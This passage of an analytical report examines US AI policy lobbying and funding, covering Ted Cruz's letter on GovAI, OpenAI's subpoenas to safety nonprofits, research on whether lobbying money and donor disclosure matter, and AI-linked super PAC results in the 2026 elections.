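Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money behind both camps has polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now see AI safety as something to support or oppose, and give less attention to civil rights as a result. Groups like hers lose out when offices sort every AI advocate into one of the two camps.

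### Ted Cruz's letter

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to complain about the influence of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and about to become its chairman, asked for a federal investigation into whether GovAI had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation, to register with the Justice Department.

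The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) prints long extracts from the letter. Cruz wrote that GovAI was based in Britain and that its American branch was a "shell" with a virtual office. He listed its activities:

- It was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.
- It had sent comments to federal agencies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI.
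- Its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington.
- It belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and a draft federal guide to misuse of AI cited it several times.

Most of this was public, and some of it was requested by federal bodies, since an agency had asked for comments and senators had invited people to speak at a Senate forum. The allegation that staff lobbied policymakers is more serious, but the extracts don't name the staff, the officials or the policy.

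Cruz's legal argument also has a gap. The law he quotes requires the agent of a foreign principal to register, but he calls GovAI the principal and concludes that GovAI should register. He may have meant that the American branch or the staff were GovAI's agents, but that argument isn't in the extracts. The extracts also contain no donor names and no figures for GovAI's income or lobbying.

Cruz linked GovAI to European governments through the conference and GovAI's research collaborations with the British institute. These links show collaboration, but not that the British government directed GovAI or paid for its work in the United States. Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024), a Reuters story, described the letter as a call to investigate European governments, but the documents Cruz requested were about GovAI's registration, its contacts with the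 Justice Department, and the department's contacts with GovAI or other foreign groups about the department's own AI programme.

Cruz asked for the documents by 12 December. GovAI told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would answer Cruz.

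Six Republican House members made a broader request in a July 2026 letter, asking the Justice Department to look for hidden foreign money in campaigns against data centres and American AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). The letter focuses on China and on groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based there. It names no AI safety nonprofit, so quoting it as evidence against safety groups in general would be a mistake. Moran, the co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, was one of the six signatories.

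The House members relied partly on reports by OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute. OpenAI has an interest in getting data centres built. The members don't mention this in their letter, though they ask for more openness about the interests of everyone else in the debate. OpenAI's report may still be accurate, but a group that had to disclose its funding could reasonably complain that OpenAI wasn't held to the same standard.

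### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a court case to ask nonprofits about their funders. Elon Musk was suing to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit business, and OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of harassment. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the conversion, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

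Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the requests sent to Encode. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz that is very hostile to the company, reproduces all nine. Several ask about ties to Musk, which were relevant to the lawsuit. Even Mowshowitz didn't object to the one about donations from Musk. Three others went much further:

| Request | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
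| No. 5 | Everyone who had ever given money to Encode, with amounts and dates |
| No. 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure and possible changes to it |
| No. 7 | All documents about SB 53, the California safety bill, or its potential effect on OpenAI |

Request 7 is the most relevant to lobbying. Encode was campaigning for SB 53, and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the demands covered his private messages with California legislators while they were still debating the bill. Complying would have shown OpenAI which legislators Encode was talking to and what it told them. A subpoena to another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly covered SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

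Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas routine and said requests for "all" documents are standard wording that lawyers then negotiate down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered comments to bring the bill into line with other standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* gives much the same account of his defence.

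The nonprofits replied that they had no connection to Musk. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Tyler Johnston is the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog that received a similar subpoena. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), he said OpenAI could have looked up the group's tax return, which showed income of less than $75,000. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

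Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator who worked with several of the groups, disputed the word "routine". Encode wasn't a party to the case, and its brief already included information about its funding. Three other groups that received subpoenas hadn't filed briefs, but like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that requests this broad would be expensive to answer or fight and would have a chilling effect.

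In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further requests by OpenAI for information about Musk's bid to buy the company and any role Meta had in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge referred to the scope of OpenAI's requests. The order limited requests for information in the main case and didn't decide whether the subpoena to Encode was lawful.

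OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, but a narrow question would have been enough. A full list of donors would have been useful mainly for other purposes. The requests revealed no hidden funder, and they did harm. Field reports that Encode, which had three employees, found lawyers to work for free, but that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

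### Does naming a funder make people trust an advocate less?

Experiments on political advertising suggest that telling people about a group's donors can make its attacks less effective. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an advertisement in which an outside group attacked a candidate, and gave some of them information about the group's donors. Those participants were more supportive of the candidate afterwards than the others.

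Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) that attacks from groups viewers had never heard of worked better than attacks from a rival candidate. The advantage disappeared when viewers learned who funded the group. An unfamiliar group with a pleasant name seems to get the benefit of the doubt until people know who pays for it. Many AI groups on both sides have pleasant names.

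Unlike these viewers, congressional staff meet the same lobbyists repeatedly, can ask questions, and can look up a lobbyist's clients before a meeting. A donor's name should therefore give them less new information. But Green-Lowe estimates that staffers have only minutes a year for AI, and people with so little time may rely heavily on a label.

A study of doctors is a closer match in one respect, because it tested professionals judging evidence in their own field. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source, and 269 responded. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down company-funded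 trials even when the methods were strong.

Even experts evidently trust research less because of who funded it, and they may discount good work along with bad. Legislative staffers probably do the same. But doctors had seen years of scandals over drug company research, and a philanthropist who funds safety groups may not arouse the same suspicion. A staffer's party probably matters too, since offices react differently to "tech billionaire" and "effective altruist". None of these experiments tested legislators or AI groups, so they can't show how much credibility an AI advocate would lose.

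They also tested plain information about donors. "Doomer Industrial Complex" includes an insult, and any effect it has might come from the insult.

### Two claims in one morning

Suppose a Senate staffer has two meetings on an AI bill. In the first, a safety advocate tells her that industry outspends his side "100 to 1". In the second, a company lobbyist tells her that the advocate belongs to a "billionaire-funded lobby". She can ask both the same five questions.

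| | "100 to 1" | "Billionaire-funded lobby" |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Do both amounts cover the same period? | Is this one year's giving or a total since the movement began? |
| Organisations | Which companies and nonprofits are included, and on which side is Anthropic? | Which groups does the donor fund, and how much of each group's income does it provide? |
| Subjects | Is this all lobbying, or an estimate for AI? | Does the money pay for policy work, or also for laboratory research? |
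| Channel | Does it include elections, grants and state lobbying? | Is this registered lobbying, grants, fellowships or election spending? |
| Source | Does it come from filings, and does it count outside firms' fees twice? | Does it come from grant records and tax returns, or from an opponent's estimate? |

The advocate's ratio of 100 to 1 has some basis. He probably reached it by counting Big Tech's lobbying on all subjects and leaving out Americans for Responsible Innovation, the largest safety group. In 2025, Big Tech spent 125 times as much on all its lobbying as the safety nonprofits did without that group, and 45 times as much with it. If only a fifth of Big Tech's lobbying was about AI, the second ratio falls to 9 to 1.

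The source can matter as much as the definition. If he had multiplied POGO's $7.5 million for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 by four and divided the result by the nonprofits' $1.8 million, he would have got about 17 to 1. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, which gives about 13 to 1. Both ratios compare company spending in 2026 with nonprofit spending in 2025 and count Anthropic as an opponent.

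The lobbyist's claim may well be true of the group the legislator met. But if he adds that the donors have spent more than a billion dollars, that total covers many years, and most of the money paid for things other than lobbying. The legislator should also ask who funds his side. Leading the Future, which his company may support, got nearly all of its money from four people.

Both visitors could have told her about the money accurately in under a minute. The advocate might say:

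> "In 2025 the five biggest tech companies reported about $81 million in federal lobbying on all subjects. The filings don't show how much of that was about AI. The safety nonprofits we have figures for reported about $1.8 million. That leaves out elections, where our side has spent tens of millions. Most of our budget comes from one foundation, which also funds two other groups that have written to you about this bill."

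And the lobbyist:

> "The group you just met with gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. Very little of that went to registered lobbying. My company reported $2 million in lobbying last quarter, on AI and several other subjects. It also pays dues to a trade association that opposes this bill, and our president gave to a super PAC that also opposes it."

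The details about the advocates' organisations are invented, and real advocates would have to supply their own. A nonprofit could do this without publishing the names of all its $50 donors, because the staffer only needs to know about the few donors who could change what the group says by withdrawing their money.

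## Does the side that spends more get its way?

In the largest study of the question, the side that spent more on lobbying won about 52 percent of the time. The study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), followed 98 federal policy disputes for four years and found that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between campaigns that succeeded and campaigns that failed.

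### How the 98 disputes turned out

The researchers picked the issues at random, so the sample isn't limited to famous fights. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an early version of the book's chapter on money, describes the method. The researchers did more than 300 interviews and collected records on more than 1,200 organisations. For each issue, they grouped the organisations into sides by what they wanted and added up each side's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, members and other resources. Then they checked who had got their way at the end of that two-year Congress, and again at the end of the next.

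The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on which resource was measured. The side with more campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time. Leech and colleagues said that if money bought influence, they would have expected the richer side to win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent.

One reason the side that spent more didn't always get its way is that rich and poor groups often work together. Telephone companies wanted Congress to end a 3 percent tax on phone bills, so they paid for a campaign and recruited consumer groups to join it. Nobody organised against them, and the House passed the bill with only two votes against. The bill still failed, because the Senate ran out of time and the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut disappeared.

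A well-funded push for change also prompts those who would lose from it to start spending, so the two sides' resources tend to rise together.

Few of the 98 disputes in the study were very lopsided, which makes it harder to apply to AI, where Big Tech outspent the safety nonprofits 45 to 1 on federal lobbying in 2025. On twelve issues, the side that wanted change had far more resources, and policy changed on five. On seven, the defenders of existing policy had far more, and policy changed on one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a big advantage may help, especially when defending existing policy.

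The nonprofits also rarely make up a whole side. In a fight over state AI laws, their allies can include record companies, unions, child safety groups and state governments. Baumgartner and colleagues would have counted all of them as one side, and the ratio would have been much lower than 45 to 1.

The study can't measure influence over which issues come up. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich group may have won its most valuable victories before the study began. One lobbyist told the researchers about an ally in Congress who voted the lobbyist's way, which the study would record as support, but wouldn't press his colleagues because he was hoping to raise money from high-tech companies.

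Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' total spending may cancel out while a few entrenched groups at the top still tend to get the policies they want. If so, a company like Meta might have influence that a comparison of totals would not show.

The data are also old. AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block* dates them to 1999 through 2002, before super PACs existed. The original researchers and a new colleague have since revisited the 98 issues. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups.

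### What donors get

Donations can buy access even if they don't decide votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted House members to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to ask for a meeting with about a dozen of its local members. Everyone who would attend had given money to political campaigns. The group described them as "local campaign donors" in its emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" in the rest.

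| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling people donors had little effect on whether they got a meeting but a large effect on whom they met. The email didn't say that they had given to the member in question. A difference as large as the one in the second row would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

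However, these percentages are based on few meetings. Eight of the 64 "donor" offices offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. The experiment also provides little evidence about policy. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the share was the same in both groups, and Congress never voted on it.

The result may not extend to other kinds of requests. An experiment with public-records requests to city governments in five states didn't find that donors got better treatment. But the law requires cities to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

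Contributions may also affect what congressional staff think. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. They asked about money through a list experiment, so that no one had to admit anything directly. Each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Some lists included an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to.

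The sensitive statement in the list experiment was about changing one's opinion of legislation after a group gave the member a contribution. The estimate was that about 45 percent of staffers had done this. But only 101 people answered the survey, 9.6 percent of those invited, and a list experiment on such a small group has a wide margin of error. The estimate also doesn't show how often a staffer's change of mind changed a vote.

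The staffers judged public opinion poorly on five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage, and often overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Staffers who had more contact with business and conservative groups made larger errors. In a second experiment, staffers considered letters from businesses more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people.

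If the same thing happens with AI, an office that hears mainly from companies could underestimate public support for regulation. Companies can also have influence without approaching an office first. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices also seek out stakeholders' views. An office may call a company it already trusts.

### Why it is easier to block a law

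Baumgartner and colleagues found that about 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature, so opponents can stop it by blocking any one of these steps. NDTV Profit reported that after the 2026 elections, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need those 60 Senate votes.

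The AI industry has an advantage when the proposal is a federal safety law. A company that opposes licensing can win even if every office it visits remains undecided, as long as nothing passes. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted licensing, had to persuade both chambers and the president.

But the industry also wants a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and it faces the same obstacles in getting one. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that a slow Congress helps Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws helps Anthropic and Public First. The two conditions occur together because states are free to legislate as long as Congress does nothing.

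### How Congress cooled on strict rules

Politico reported that by May 2024 the lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta had gained the upper hand in Washington. The lobbyists argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

The article's best evidence was that legislators had changed how they talked about AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that the most advanced systems "freaked" him out, and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he said he would need to know what harm a law was supposed to stop. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues doubted that advanced models were so dangerous.

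The timing fits both an effective campaign and other explanations. Lieu was asking others to name a specific threat, and he might have done so even if IBM had never called. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and belongs to a party that generally dislikes new regulation, so he may have needed little persuading. The safety groups were also lobbying during those months, and one of their donors was paying for fellows in several Senate offices.

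Later that year, the Associated Press described how the industry lobbied Congress, in a story carried by ABC News. Industry lobbyists brought slides and briefing papers and presented themselves as a source of information. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who works on AI, said their "constant theme" was that Congress shouldn't copy the European Union. Craig Albright of BSA said he was "pushing on an open door" because offices wanted to learn.

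Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, praised the same approach of offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote. He said it builds trust and called it "incredibly powerful". But the industry could do far more of it. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, compared academics' position to trying to explain something in the front row at a heavy metal concert.

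Lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the campaign had worked, because no bill regulating AI was advancing. That is weak evidence, since most proposals stall anyway and Congress had gone for years without passing a general privacy law or many other technology bills. Crediting the lobbying would require evidence of a bill that had the votes to pass until the companies lobbied against it.

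### Six decisions on AI

The next table lists the main decisions from 2024 to 2026 and, for each one, the side that needed something new to happen. "Industry" here means the companies that opposed strict rules, so it usually excludes Anthropic.

| Decision | Who wanted the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, September 2024 | Safety groups | Governor's veto |
| Ban on state AI laws, US Senate, July 2025 | Industry | Removed, 99 votes to 1 |
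| SB 53, California, September 2025 | Safety groups | Signed, milder than SB 1047 |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Industry | Issued, but state laws stay in force unless courts strike them down |
| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Safety groups | Signed after the governor weakened it |
| National law overriding state rules, 2026 | Industry | Not passed by the November election |

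The side that wanted change got nothing in three of the six cases and part of what it first asked for in the other three. No dollar totals exist for either side on any of these decisions.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and Google and OpenAI opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Rogelberg, Newsom thought it was too broad and could stifle innovation. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. Company lobbying may have helped persuade him, but so may opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Most of the leading AI companies are also based in California, and a governor has reasons to worry about losing them even if they don't lobby.

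The House included a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the tax and spending bill. OpenAI and Google supported the ban, and Anthropic and the safety groups opposed it. The ban's supporters spent far more on federal lobbying, but the Senate rejected it by a wide margin.

The safety groups can't take all the credit either. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) attributes the failure to a backlash in both parties. Republican governors wanted to keep their own powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and the use of musicians' voices, and she withdrew from a compromise with Ted Cruz just before the vote.

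The 99 votes to remove the ban also overstate how many senators had opposed it. Some, including Cruz, had supported the ban and voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed and it no longer had a realistic chance of passing.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another safety bill written by Scott Wiener. The industry was spending more by then, and Meta had just announced a super PAC for California races. If spending alone decided the outcome, SB 53 should have had a worse chance than the vetoed bill.

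But SB 53 was a much easier bill to sign. It required less of developers than SB 1047, and it drew on the advice of an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI says it didn't oppose the bill. The companies' earlier opposition may have influenced what Wiener left out, but a count of wins and losses would record the bill's signing only as a defeat for them.

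Issue One claims that technology companies' 2025 lobbying "paid off" and calls President Trump's December executive order one of their biggest wins. The companies did want something like it. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Issue One says it imposed a moratorium on AI regulation and blocks state laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Lau and colleagues report that legal experts thought the draft went beyond the president's authority.

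The order is also poor evidence that lobbying money works. The same companies, with the same lobbyists, failed to get a ban through Congress in July. Trump then asked Congress to attach one to the annual defence bill, but Republicans were divided, with Governor Ron DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley against it and Cruz in favour. The industry got the order from Trump, who could act without Congress. His adviser David Sacks had been arguing against AI regulation for months. Sacks had influence because of his job, and lobbying reports don't record that kind of influence.

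In November 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act and the bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Leading the Future announced that it would spend millions of dollars to defeat Alex Bores, the bill's lead sponsor, in his race for Congress. Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The version that Lau and colleagues describe would have banned the release of some high-risk models. Both sides could reasonably call the result a partial win. It's unclear whether the threat to Bores affected Hochul, who was facing an election of her own and had heard from companies directly.

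Congress didn't pass a national framework before the 2026 midterms, despite record lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia and support from the president. The White House also pressured individual states. It pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The administration doesn't file lobbying reports, so spending figures don't include this pressure.

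Local voters went the other way on data centres. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted in November to restrict them.

Spending can also be a response to a decision. Anthropic's heavy lobbying in the quarter when it came under export controls was more likely a result of the controls than a cause of them.

### Alex Bores

Bores lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026, although he had more AI money behind him than against him. Rogelberg reports that safety-aligned super PACs spent $19 million to help him and that Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. Micah Lasher won by 39.1 percent to 35 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

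The candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat lost, but the winner, Lasher, is no friendlier to the group. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies on both sides that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

He had other advantages over Bores. The retiring congressman had chosen him as his successor, according to the headline of NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He was also expected to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Together with Leading the Future's money, that made $18 million that worked against Bores, almost as much as the safety groups spent for him.

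The attacks may even have helped Bores. He was not close to being the frontrunner when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, November 2025). Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and candidates in crowded races often start low. The $19 million also came after the attacks began, so the effect of the backlash can't be separated from that of his supporters' advertising.

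### The results in November

By the simplest count, Leading the Future did better than Public First in the midterms. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85 percent) won, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59 percent) won.

These percentages mostly reflect which candidates the groups chose, so they are a poor measure of the spending's effect. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, says most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost.

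Both networks concentrated on the primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to the Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS. Primaries are a better place to look for an effect, since voters know less about the candidates and can't choose by party. But a candidate who wins a primary can still lose the general election. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* lists Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina among Leading the Future's successes that spring. She lost to a Democrat in November, as did Aaron Flint of Montana, who had the group's backing in his primary and Trump's endorsement.

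The group's most expensive general election defeat was that of Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Miller and colleagues put the spending on her at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million. Money rarely overcomes a national swing of that size, and the group's money arrived when she was already in danger. Her defeat doesn't show that the advertisements failed, since she might have lost by more without them.

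The swing to the Democrats helped some safety-aligned candidates and hurt others. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won with help from Public First. Several Republicans backed by the network lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him.

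Public First's most persuasive result is probably Representative Valerie Foushee's primary win in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million. The race was close, so even a small effect from the spending could have decided it. But Foushee was the incumbent and might have won without the money.

A better test would compare similar districts where a group did and didn't spend, or randomly choose which areas see its advertisements and then poll voters. Neither network has published a test like this, and a count of winners among 17 or 48 hand-picked candidates can't replace one.

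Winners also don't always do what their backers want. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, had Leading the Future's backing but supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another main beneficiary, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News before the election that the industry's spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. Votes in that Congress will be better evidence of the spending's influence than the election results are.

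The spending may matter most for its effect on politicians it never targeted. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signals that anyone who pushes regulation without the industry's input will face attacks, while Public First signals that they will have support.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than super PACs. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But voters who dislike AI won't necessarily base their votes on it. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters.

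Fiefia criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign and won a seat in Utah's state Senate. Axios treated his win as a sign that challenging the industry isn't politically toxic. But Fiefia is one of the legislators who kept challenging it. Election results don't show how many others, if any, dropped an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores, and finding out would mean asking them.
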